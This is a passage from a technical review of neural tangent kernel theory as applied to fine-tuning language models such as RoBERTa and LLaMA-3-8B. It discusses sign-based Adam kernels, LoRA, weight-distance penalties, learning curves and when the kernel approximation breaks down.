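The toy network f(x) = a·w·x shows why a small residual helps. At a = w = x = 1, raising both weights by ε/2 raises the linearised model's output by ε and the real output by ε + ε²/4. For ε = 1, the linearised model's error is 25% of the change it predicts, and the gradient's entries grow by 50%. For ε = 0.1, these figures are 2.5% and 5%. Relative error matters because every change shrinks to zero in the limit, so the formal definition divides both sides of the linearisation condition by the largest initial loss derivative.

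Unlike Sun and Raskutti's transformer theorem, this one allows pre-training to change the network's features substantially. However, it does not cover fine-tuning with a new random output layer, whose initial outputs are unrelated to the labels no matter how wide the network is.

There is little direct evidence that wider models come closer to solving these tasks without training. Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base (768 units wide) with RoBERTa-large (1,024 units). From the smaller model to the larger, the average loss derivative fell on four of nine tasks, stayed the same on two (including SST-2) and rose on three. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate width. On four of the sentence-pair tasks, the derivative was between 0.47 and 0.56 for both models, about what a model undecided between two labels would give, so these models are far from the limit in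 which the derivative is zero.

### A sign-based kernel for Adam

People usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Each step therefore depends on the history of training, and the ordinary NTK does not describe it. Early in training with a small step size, though, the gradients have hardly changed, so dividing each one by its recent size leaves little more than its sign. Every weight then moves up or down by the same amount. For this simplified optimiser, Malladi and colleagues derive the kernel

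k(x, x′) = g(x)·sign(g(x′)),

where the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1.

The sign-based kernel is not symmetric. Suppose a network has two weights, with gradients (3, 0.1) for one review and (1, −2) for another. The ordinary kernel value is 2.8 in both directions. With the sign-based kernel, a step that raises the second review's output also raises the first's, with a kernel value of 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, but a step that raises the first review's output lowers the second's, with a value of 1 − 2 = −1.

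Each step also uses only the sign of the error. An error of 0.01 produces as large an update as an error of 1, so the residual no longer decays exponentially, and the learning-curve formulas for ridge regression do not carry over to this kernel without further work. The theorem also has to assume that the fine-tuning step size shrinks along with the initial loss derivative, because otherwise the weights would move just as far when there was almost nothing to learn.

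Training with only the signs of the gradients is a reasonable approximation to Adam for short runs. With 16 examples per class, sign-based training reached 87.6% on SST-2, against 88.3% for Adam. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, sign-based training did better, with 62.1% against 56.8%. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work showing that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large, for example late in training.

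Solving a regression with an asymmetric kernel is also difficult, so Malladi and colleagues tried a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. The two versions usually performed alike, but not on TREC, which sorts questions into six types. With 16 examples per class, the asymmetric kernel got just over 20% right, the symmetric version 58%, and fine-tuning with Adam 80%. Because the theory supports the asymmetric kernel and not the symmetric one, they suspect that the solver caused the low score.

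### Low-rank fine-tuning and its kernel

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 12,288 entries, compared with 589,824 in W. In the version Malladi and colleagues analyse, B starts with random Gaussian entries and A starts at zero, so the network's outputs are unchanged at first.

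Let G be the gradient of the output with respect to W. The gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, and the gradient with respect to B is zero because A is zero. LoRA's kernel therefore consists of inner products between randomly projected gradients. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection to enough dimensions nearly preserves the inner products among a fixed set of vectors. With suitable scaling, LoRA's kernel on the training set is therefore close to that of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) behaves like kernel regression, LoRA does too.

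A rank of 8 is small for this lemma. If G is the product of a single layer input and a single backpropagated signal, the projection typically changes G's squared length by about √(2/8), or 50%. Errors from different matrices are independent, so they partly cancel. If 24 matrices contributed equally, the typical error in the whole kernel would be about 10%.

Malladi and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar accuracy on several prompted tasks, and that kernel regression with their respective kernels also gave similar accuracy. They applied the same argument to the random subspaces that Aghajanyan and colleagues used.

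Even in the kernel regime, LoRA can predict differently from full fine-tuning. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, derive the difference on the training set for squared loss. Each method corrects only the part of the residual that its gradients can express, so the difference is the part that full fine-tuning can correct and LoRA can't. This part is probably zero with a few dozen examples, because 32 reviews with two outputs each give only 64 numbers to fit, while even one LoRA-adapted matrix has 12,288 trainable parameters. Predictions for new inputs can still differ, because solving the regression multiplies by K⁻¹, which magnifies small errors in the kernel along directions with small eigenvalues.

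Zheng and Proutiere choose the starting values of B and A from the data instead of at random, and report faster convergence and better results than other forms of LoRA. They assume that the linearised model is accurate and cite earlier work for this, so their results are not a new test of it.

### Fourteen tasks on RoBERTa-base

Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks with RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters. Eight tasks involve single sentences (sentiment, subjectivity, question type and news topic), and six involve pairs of sentences (entailment and paraphrase). They took the prompts from Gao and colleagues, and for each task drew five training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64, plus validation sets of the same size for choosing settings. The kernel's predictions could include the pre-trained output f0, multiplied by a scale chosen on the validation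 set.

The table compares fine-tuning by SGD with regression using the ordinary empirical NTK. Each cell gives the fine-tuning score, then the kernel score, as percentages. The last column comes from an appendix and averages scores over three training sets instead of five. MRPC scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
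| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| CR (product reviews) | 93.3 / 93.2 | 94.3 / 93.7 | 94.3 / 94.4 |
| RTE (entailment) | 60.0 / 60.0 | 68.9 / 66.5 | 76.3 / 74.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 65.7 / 57.8 | 77.3 / 65.5 | 83.9 / 74.6 |
| TREC (question type) | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |

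By their count, the kernel consistently solves 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 show kernel behaviour during fine-tuning. These counts depend on thresholds that they picked by hand, as they acknowledge:

- The kernel solves a task if it reaches 90% of the fine-tuned network's score.
- Linearisation holds if the linearised model achieves at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning brings.
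- Fixed features holds if the average relative change in the kernel's entries is below 2.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about the number of solved tasks. Elsewhere it states that 10 tasks come within 10% of fine-tuning, but in its average scores for SGD, 11 do so at both sample sizes (all except MNLI, SNLI and TREC).

The 90% threshold is also easy to pass when the pre-trained model is good. On CR, RoBERTa-base scored 86.2% before fine-tuning, and 90% of the fine-tuned score is 84.0%, so a kernel that learned nothing would have passed. The actual kernel reached 93.2%, so the raw scores are stronger evidence than the count.

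### How well the two conditions held

The linearised model gives a more direct test. These results are for Adam with 64 examples per class. The last column is the average relative change in the symmetric sign-based kernel.

| Task | Before training | Linearised model | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement | Change in kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% | 0.34 |
| CR | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 104% | 0.36 |
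| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% | 0.59 |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% | 0.62 |

The linearised model accounts for essentially all of the improvement on the two review tasks, but about a quarter of it on SNLI. With 16 examples per class, it scored 47.2% on SNLI, lower than the model had scored before training.

All four tasks pass the test for fixed features, but its threshold of 2 allows the average kernel entry to change by twice its original size. On SST-2 the entries changed by about a third, which is too much to call them "nearly unchanged". Much of this change may be harmless if it mainly rescales the kernel, which affects only training speed.

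SNLI passes the test for fixed features but mostly fails the one for linearisation, probably because the kernel changed enough to matter and the threshold was too loose to detect it. The gradients could instead have all rotated together, which would make the Taylor expansion around θ0 wrong but leave the kernel unchanged, since it depends only on their inner products. The network would then still follow kernel regression, but regression with the pre-trained kernel also did badly on SNLI.

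On SNLI, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 7.9 points with 16 examples per class, 11.8 with 64 and 9.3 with 512. The gap kept growing on MNLI and MRPC, to 11.0 and 8.5 points, and fell steadily on TREC. But the kernel's errors increased relative to fine-tuning's on both SNLI and TREC. On SNLI, it made 23% more errors than fine-tuning with 16 examples per class, 52% more with 64 and 58% more with 512. On TREC, it made about twice as many errors at the smallest size and four times as many at the largest. Malladi and colleagues measured the two conditions only with 16 and 64 examples per class, so the larger runs show how accurate the kernel is but not whether training stayed in the kernel regime.

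### How much depends on the prompt

The theory predicts that kernel regression does worse without a good prompt, and it did. With 16 SST-2 examples per class and a new output layer instead of a prompt, fine-tuning by SGD got 79.7% and the kernel got 62.3%. Malladi and colleagues had first fitted the output layer with the other layers frozen, so the gap does not come from starting with random output weights. With 512 examples per class, the kernel still trailed by 5.5 points without the prompt, compared with one point with it.

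A less drastic change had a similar effect. When the prompt omitted "It was" and left only a blank after the review, fine-tuning still got 88.1% with 16 examples per class, but the kernel dropped to 78.3%. Fine-tuning may make up for a poor prompt by changing the model's features, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

They also attribute the kernel's failure on three tasks to the prompts. For SNLI and MNLI, the prompt joins the two sentences with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", and "Maybe" often makes the result ungrammatical. For TREC, the prompt adds only a colon between the blank and the question. These explanations are plausible, but their experiments with other prompts covered six different tasks, so nobody knows whether the kernel would have succeeded on these three with better wording.

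The entailment tasks also do not fit the idea that fine-tuning is linear when the model already nearly solves the task. RoBERTa-base did much better than chance on SNLI and MNLI before fine-tuning, but the kernel failed on both. The kernel matched fine-tuning with 16 examples per class on RTE, where the model had started close to chance. Malladi and colleagues call the behaviour of these tasks a deeper mystery.

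### Penalising distance from the pre-trained weights

Another approach is to keep the parameters near θ0 during fine-tuning. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add the penalty (τ/2)‖θ − θ0‖² to the sum of squared errors. The ridge formula has the same penalty, but here it applies to the real network. They switch the penalty off whenever it would work against reducing the training error.

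Let ‖r0‖ be the length of the residual over the whole training set, and L the most that the training outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights. The errors push the weights away from θ0 at a speed of at most 2L‖r0‖, and the penalty pulls them back at τ times their distance. At time t, therefore,

‖θ − θ0‖ ≤ (2L‖r0‖/τ) × (1 − exp(−τt)).

The distance can never exceed 2L‖r0‖/τ. Without a penalty, the corresponding limit is 2L‖r0‖t, which grows for as long as training continues.

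A second theorem turns this into a limit on the difference between the real network's training outputs and those of the linearised model. If H is the most that the gradients can change per unit of movement in the weights, the difference is at most

2L²‖r0‖ × (1 + 4H‖r0‖/τ) × (t − (1 − exp(−τt))/τ).

This limit still grows with training time, and a stronger penalty does not always lower it. With no penalty it becomes 4L²H‖r0‖²t², and with an extremely strong one it becomes 2L²‖r0‖t, which is larger in short runs. This happens because the proof compares the penalised network with a linearised model trained without the penalty. A very strong penalty holds the real network at its starting outputs while the linearised model keeps learning.

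In the version without a penalty, the bound on the difference falls by a factor of 100 if pre-training makes the residual norm ‖r0‖ ten times smaller.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues then varied the penalty while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. The table shows some of their settings. "Distance" is how far the weights moved, and "difference" is how much the outputs of the real and linearised models differ.

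| Penalty τ | CoLA distance | CoLA difference | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 difference | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
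| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A stronger penalty always kept the weights closer to θ0, as the theory requires, but its effect on the difference in outputs was smaller and less consistent. On SST-2, the strongest penalty cut the distance from θ0 by 88% but the difference in outputs by only 39%. Weak penalties made that difference larger than it was with no penalty. Distance in weight space is therefore a poor measure of how linear a network is.

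A penalty of 10 looks like a reasonable compromise. It reduced the difference by 24% on CoLA and 17% on SST-2, and accuracy stayed within half a point of training without a penalty. These runs used cross-entropy and a version of Adam, while the theorems assume squared loss and gradient descent. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their analysis of linearity applies only to training with the explicit penalty. It offers a way to push fine-tuning towards the kernel regime, but it can't show whether ordinary fine-tuning is already there.

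### Eigenvalues, training error and test accuracy

The same paper's predictions of performance rest on a theorem about the kernel's eigenvalues. Since a ridge δ leaves a fraction δ/(δ + λ) of each component of the labels unlearned, the total squared training error must lie between

(δ/(δ + λmax))² ‖y‖² and (δ/(δ + λmin))² ‖y‖².

This theorem limits training error only. It contains no test inputs, so it can't limit the generalisation gap.

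Even for training error, the theorem's range is very wide in practice. In one of their kernels, computed from 32 examples, the largest eigenvalue was about 0.003 and the smallest about 0.000002. With their ridge of 0.0001, the theorem allows a training error anywhere from 0.1% to 96% of the squared length of the labels.

The theorem also gives little reason to expect better performance from a lower condition number, (λmax + δ)/(λmin + δ), the predictor that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose. The smallest eigenvalue is almost always close to zero, so a higher condition number mostly reflects a larger top eigenvalue. By the theorem, a larger top eigenvalue lowers the smallest possible training error but does not change the largest.

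The evidence for the link is a correlation across four tasks:

| Task | Condition number (keys, three layers) | Accuracy | Condition number (queries and values, two layers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3% | 9,490 | 73.2% |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6% | 6,413 | 82.8% |
| Yelp | 39 | 88.2% | 4,167 | 88.2% |
| IMDb | 10 | 89.5% | 5,899 | 89.5% |

Keys, queries and values are three of the weight matrices in a transformer's attention layers. When only the keys were trained, accuracy rose as the condition number fell. When queries and values were trained in two layers, IMDb had both a higher condition number and a higher accuracy than Yelp, although the text describes this correlation as perfect. IMDb and Yelp were also an exception in OPT-125M, a small language model.

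Within a single task, the condition number had little effect on accuracy. On IMDb it ranged from 10 to 5,899 depending on which matrices they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. They attribute such cases to keeping the ridge fixed when it should change with the number and type of trained weights. A simpler explanation is that the four tasks differ in difficulty, and the condition number happens to rank them in roughly the same order.

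The calculation is at least cheap. For Yelp, computing the kernel from 32 examples took about four minutes, and fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

### Measurements on LLaMA-3-8B

RoBERTa-base is small by current standards. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, examined LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They were testing a way to save memory by sending gradients through only some of the token positions in each text. They used NTK theory to choose the positions, so they checked whether fine-tuning stayed close to the kernel regime.

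On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the weights in every group of layers changed on average by at most about 1.1% of their original size, even when gradients passed through every position. Kowsher and Chen call this only indirect evidence, because a small change in the weights can still alter the kernel.

They therefore compared kernels before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the two are proportional. On BoolQ, with gradients passing through 100 positions, the scores ranged from 0.955 to 0.990. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, and nearly all the change happened in the first of four epochs.

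These figures are encouraging, but the kernels appear to be inner products of the model's hidden activations, so they leave out the earlier layers' contributions to the full NTK.

The score can also stay high despite large changes to the kernel, because the largest eigenvalues dominate it. Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 10 and five of 1, and fine-tuning replaces all five weaker directions with new ones. The score would still be 100/105, or 0.95. This could happen in practice, since Kowsher and Chen found that a few directions dominate their kernels. These changes could matter a great deal if the task depends on the weaker directions.

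Kowsher and Chen use the kernel to guide the design of the method, without claiming that fine-tuning is exactly linear, and this was partly successful. The theory predicts that in models that read from left to right, later positions carry the most information for fine-tuning. On commonsense and mathematical reasoning, training through the last 300 positions matched or slightly exceeded training through all of them. But the theory also predicts that, in the ideal case, the last position alone should be enough. With only the last 10 positions, accuracy on mathematical reasoning was 40%, compared with 83% for the full sequence. Kowsher and Chen attribute the difference to optimisation, because the theory describes what training can eventually reach, not what it reaches in a limited number of steps.

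## How the kernel approximation fails, and the part sample size plays

On some tasks, such as SNLI, kernel regression fell further behind fine-tuned RoBERTa as the training set grew. We might expect this in general, because more examples usually force the weights to move further from where training began, and the linearised model is accurate only near that starting point.

### More examples move the weights further

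In the linearised model, fine-tuning ends at the weights nearest to θ0 that fit every label, and the squared distance to them is r0ᵀK⁻¹r0. Each new example adds a constraint, so the distance cannot shrink. Suppose each review has a kernel value of 1 with itself. Fitting one review that needs a correction of 1 moves the weights a distance of 1. If a second review has a kernel value of 0.5 with the first and needs the same correction, the distance rises only to 1.15. If it needs the opposite correction, the distance doubles to 2. Additional examples therefore strain the linear approximation most when similar inputs need different corrections.

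Under the power laws introduced earlier, the squared distance grows as n^(1−a). Wei and colleagues measured a = −0.089 for a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10, and at that value a hundred times as much data increases the squared distance about 150-fold. The main error in the Taylor expansion is proportional to the squared distance, while the corrections that the labels require stay the same size. The relative error would therefore also grow about 150-fold, if the network curves about equally in all the directions in which the weights move.

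Pre-training reduces how far the weights move by shrinking the residual. When the squared distance they move grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, n, a residual ten times smaller in every direction allows about a hundred times as many examples before the weights move as far.

In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) measured the effect in networks with random starting weights. They split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and trained several image classifiers and their linearised versions to tell the groups apart. The weights moved further when the training set was larger. Some networks did much better than their linearised versions, but mostly on the larger sets.

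The training method also affects how far the weights move. *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (2023) reports that noisier gradient descent, with larger steps or smaller batches, moved the weights of a convolutional network further even in the kernel regime. The noise level at which test error began to change depended on the size of the training set.

### How much width the theorems need

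The wider a network is, the less its gradients change for a given movement of its weights. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, restate a known result for random starting weights that, within any fixed distance R of the start, the second derivatives of the output are at most of order 1/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors, once the width m is large enough for that R. The linearisation error is then at most of order R²/√m. If R² grows in proportion to the number of training examples n, √m must also grow in proportion to n to keep this bound constant, so ten times as many examples would need a hundred times the width.

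This is a rough calculation, and formal theorems often require greater width. The theorem that Arora and colleagues build on requires a width of at least order n⁶. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) still relies on a result that requires the width to exceed an unspecified polynomial in n. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) notes that explicit error bounds for trained networks of finite width remain scarce. So nobody can calculate the sample size at which a network 1,024 units wide should leave the kernel regime.

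Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that the equivalence between networks and kernels applies when the width is much larger than the training set. Nearly all over-parameterised networks on natural tasks have far more training examples than units per layer, but still have enough weights to fit every example. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples is an exception. RoBERTa-large is 1,024 units wide, and the opening example uses 32 film reviews. The full SST-2 training set has more examples than the network has units per layer.

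### Learning curves of networks and their kernels

Vyas and colleagues compared how quickly networks and their kernels improve with more data. They trained one convolutional network from random weights to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and another to tell whether a photographed house-number digit was odd or even. They trained each network's infinite-width NTK, and its empirical NTK at the starting weights, on the same task. All the models used squared loss and the same training settings. The exponents describe how fast each model's share of misclassified test images falls as the training set grows.

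| Model | Exponent, dogs and horses | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent, digits | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times | 0.22 | 23 times |
| Empirical NTK | 0.185 | 42 times | 0.19 | 38 times |

The halving figures assume a pure power law, but the curves that Vyas and colleagues fitted also level off at a minimum error. The network's error on dogs and horses fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 8.1% with 4,000, so it took eight times as much data to nearly halve the error. Halving it again, to 4.1%, took sixteen times as much.

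A comparison at a single small sample size could have missed the network's advantage over the infinite-width NTK. On dogs and horses, the network did no better than the NTK on small training sets, and it overtook the NTK only because it improved faster with more data. On the digits, it was better even on the smallest training sets.

The result holds for a wide range of settings. Networks of width 16 and 1,024 had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, compared with 0.307 at the standard width of 64. Full-batch training, training without momentum and training to convergence gave 0.29 to 0.31. But cutting the step size by a factor of 1,000 lowered the exponent to 0.204, slightly below that of the infinite-width NTK. Large steps therefore account for much of the network's advantage on this task, which fits the suggestion by Malladi and colleagues that a large step size took RoBERTa out of the kernel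 regime. Vyas and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the small-step runs at other widths. On a small synthetic task, the network still beat its kernels when the steps were so small that shrinking them further made no difference.

Greater width eventually made the networks worse. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the dog-and-horse network first lowered its test error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The empirical NTK's error fell steadily towards the same value from above. The rise in the network's error was clearer on the digits, with 1,000 examples and widths up to 4,096. Both networks did best at widths where they could still change their features.

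Vyas and colleagues tried to improve the approximation by also keeping the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, but the resulting model still did not match the network's learning curve.

### Kernels from trained networks

All these networks started from random weights, so the exponents do not show how fine-tuning compares with the kernel of a pre-trained model. In an experiment that comes closer to this comparison, they trained the dog-and-horse network on n images, then used the empirical NTK at the final weights for kernel regression on the same images. The regression's test error nearly matched the network's, so the change in the kernel explains the network's advantage.

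When Vyas and colleagues used each network's kernel for regression on only 500 images, the error kept falling as the network's own training set grew to about a million. But a kernel taken after a fixed amount of training improved more slowly with more data than the network did. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, lower than the 0.185 of the kernel at random weights.

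The kernel trained on 64,000 images had lower errors than the one trained on 16,000, despite its slightly lower exponent. It had already learned most of the task, so a few labelled images were enough for good accuracy and further images added little. A pre-trained kernel could similarly predict performance well on a few dozen examples but underestimate what a few hundred thousand would achieve. The analogy is loose because these kernels were trained on the same task they were tested on, whereas real pre-training uses different tasks.

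Vyas and colleagues also tracked the kernel during a training run on 64,000 images. The network behaved like its initial kernel for about the first 140 steps, or half an epoch. It then diverged, and its kernel improved at a steady rate on logarithmic axes until training error fell below 5%, after 32 epochs. Earlier studies had reported that the kernel changes quickly for a few epochs and then slows down. Both accounts can describe the same data, because steady improvement on logarithmic axes looks like a slowdown on ordinary ones.

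### Randomness in a finite network's kernel

Finite networks can also do worse than their infinite-width kernels. The random starting weights give the entries of the empirical NTK a variance of order 1/m. This adds an error of order 1/m to the predictions, and more data doesn't remove it.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, studied when this error begins to matter. They trained networks 1,000 units wide to learn polynomials of a single direction in the input. For every setting they used 20 training sets and 20 random initialisations, 400 networks in all. On this task the error of the infinite-width NTK falls as 1/n², which is unusually fast, because the target is an eigenfunction of the kernel. The two errors are equal when

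1/n² ≈ 1/m, or n ≈ √m.

For a width of m = 1,000, √m is about 32. The calculation leaves out constants, so the real threshold could be several times higher or lower, but it grew roughly as √m in the experiments.

Few real tasks have such steep learning curves. If the infinite-width error falls as n^(−α), then by the same argument the threshold is about m^(1/α). With m = 1,000, that is 1,000 examples for α = 1 and a million for α = 0.5. For the exponent of 0.16 that Wei and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, no dataset would be large enough to reach the threshold. Kernel randomness is thus mainly a problem on easy tasks, where the rest of the error falls quickly as n grows.

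Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces error because their random deviations partly cancel. Suppose the infinite-width error is b and each network's deviation adds v. If the deviations are independent and average to zero, the mean prediction of 20 networks has an error of b + v/20. At the threshold, where b = v, averaging removes 47.5% of a single network's error. Far below the threshold, it removes almost none. Atanasov and colleagues found that averaging the kernels and then doing one regression worked even better for networks in the kernel regime. The two methods give different results because predictions depend on the inverse of the kernel matrix.

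Feature learning raises the threshold because it strengthens the kernel along the target, which makes the random part relatively less important. Networks that learned features beat the infinite-width NTK over a middle range of sample sizes, but they also fell behind it given enough data.

In fine-tuning, every run from one pre-trained model starts from the same θ0 and so has the same kernel. In the kernel regime, runs on the same examples therefore converge to the same predictions, and averaging does not improve them. A new output layer with random weights restores some of the variation between runs. The randomness of pre-training is fixed in θ0, and another pre-training run would have produced a different kernel, perhaps a better one for the task.

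This adds no error to the forecast if one uses the empirical NTK at θ0, because its eigenvalues and alignment already include the random variation of that particular run. It would add error only if one used an infinite-width kernel. Averaging models fine-tuned from several separately pre-trained networks might reduce the test error, but Atanasov and colleagues trained only from random weights, and the 1/m variance depends on those weights being independent.

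### Tasks on which the kernel wins

Learning features does not always help. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues created tasks by relabelling CIFAR-10 images according to the sign of a single eigenfunction of a network's NTK at initialisation. Both the networks and their linearised models became less accurate as the eigenvalue fell, but the linearised models were much more accurate on these tasks.

To find out why, they trained a ResNet18 on the 400th eigenfunction. During such training, the kernel rotates towards the function the network is fitting and otherwise changes little. This let the network reach a low training error much sooner than its linearised version. A linear model that used the trained network's kernel also learned quickly, but its test accuracy was much lower than with the original kernel, and this drop appeared within a few epochs. The kernel had adapted to the training labels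 in a way that did not carry over to new images.

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classes, the same kind of rotation greatly improved test accuracy for some models. The eigenfunction labels are artificial because they were chosen to suit the kernel. If a pre-trained kernel already fits its new task well, then, as with those labels, changing it may help little and could do harm. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not test this on fine-tuned models, but they argue that a network linearised after training should suit new targets similar to the one it has learned.

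Göring and colleagues argue that the amount of feature learning is separate from its usefulness. They measured how far the NTK moved during training with true labels and with shuffled ones. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the distance did not differ between the two, as it should have if movement indicated useful features. For a fully connected network learning synthetic "staircase" functions, the distance did differ above about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by a constant removed the difference and barely affected the test error.

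The evidence supports their claim about amounts, but some movement is still necessary for a network to beat its kernel, because a network whose NTK never changed would make the same predictions as the kernel. In fine-tuning, a measured change in the kernel is therefore a reason to doubt the kernel's forecast, but we can't tell from it whether the real error will be higher or lower.

### Cross-entropy and unlimited training

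With squared loss, the weights stop moving once the outputs match the labels. In their review of kernel theory, Li and colleagues describe a theorem for two-layer networks trained with this loss. For any chosen tolerance, a wide enough network stays within that tolerance of the kernel's prediction for every input throughout training.

Cross-entropy has no such stopping point when the labels are certain, because the loss reaches zero only at an infinite output. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved what this does to the kernel. Their argument is by contradiction:

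- Suppose the empirical NTK stays close to its infinite-width limit throughout training.
- Its smallest eigenvalue on the training set then stays above some positive number, so every training error shrinks to zero.
- The outputs must therefore grow without limit, and so must some of the weights.
- Weights that grow without limit make the kernel grow too, so it can't have stayed close to its limit.

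The theorem covers fully connected and residual networks of any finite width. At some point in training, some entry of the kernel must differ from its limit by at least λ0/(2n²), where n is the number of training examples and λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. For 32 examples, that is λ0/2,048. This minimum shrinks as n grows, but the real change can be much bigger, so large training sets aren't necessarily safer. When Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 500 to tell odd digits from even ones for 100,000 epochs, the kernel values they tracked kept growing. They have not proved that the kernel grows without limit, or how fast it grows.

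Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few epochs, so the kernel approximation can still hold with cross-entropy loss. For any fixed training time, a wide enough network stays close to its kernel approximation. The approximation fails when the width is fixed and training continues indefinitely.

A single training example shows how slowly the trouble develops. Let its kernel value with itself be 1 and its initial output 0, and keep the kernel fixed. The output f at time t then satisfies

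f + exp(f) − 1 = t.

The predicted probability of the right label reaches 90% at about t = 10, 99% at t = 103 and 99.9% at t = 1,005. Each of the last two steps takes about ten times as long as the one before and raises the output by about 2.3. With this kernel, the distance the weights travel equals the output, so it grows only logarithmically with training time and is 4.6 when the probability reaches 99%.

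Adam weakens this protection. When it behaves like sign-based training, the output can keep growing at nearly full speed until someone stops the run.

Plenk and colleagues prove that either of two changes keeps a wide network near its linearised model however long it trains, even with cross-entropy loss. One is label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 100% to, say, 95%. In a two-class task, the ideal output is then ln 19, or about 2.9, so the outputs can converge instead of growing indefinitely.

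The other is a penalty of (τ/2)‖θ − θ0‖² on the distance from the starting weights. Training never raises the sum of the loss and the penalty, so

‖θ − θ0‖ ≤ √(2 × initial loss / τ).

The loss here is summed over all n examples. For a model that starts undecided between two labels, the initial loss is n ln 2, so the limit on how far the weights can move grows as √n. With the same penalty, a hundred times as many examples raise that limit tenfold. Keeping the limit fixed as the training set grows requires raising τ in proportion to n.

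The theorem assumes random starting weights, but it gives the same kind of guarantee for cross-entropy that *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* gives for squared loss. The networks studied by Vyas and colleagues departed from their kernels under squared loss, so cross-entropy can't account for those results.

### Fine-tuning at more than one sample size

Most of this evidence comes from networks that started with random weights. In the most direct test so far on a fine-tuned language model, Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa with its linearised model at two sample sizes. On QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, the pre-trained model scored 51.2%. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning raised the score to 63.1%, and the linearised model reached 57.5%, about half of that improvement. With 64 per class, the scores were 74.2% and 60.4%,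 and the linearised model's share of the improvement fell to 40%.

That is what one would expect if the approximation became less accurate with more data, but the results on MNLI and SNLI went the other way. With 16 examples per class, the linearised model did worse than the pre-trained one on both tasks, and with 64 it recovered part of the improvement from fine-tuning. The scores also varied by several points between training sets, and two sample sizes are too few to show a trend.

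*A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) covers a much wider range of sample sizes but doesn't include a kernel comparison. It fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 50 to 7,800 sequences from a shape-matching task unlike those in its pre-training. Training loss fell more gradually on larger sets, and training on 500 sequences gave better accuracy than training on fewer, despite a higher training loss. Kernel regression also takes longer to fit a larger set, so these results can't distinguish kernel behaviour from feature learning.

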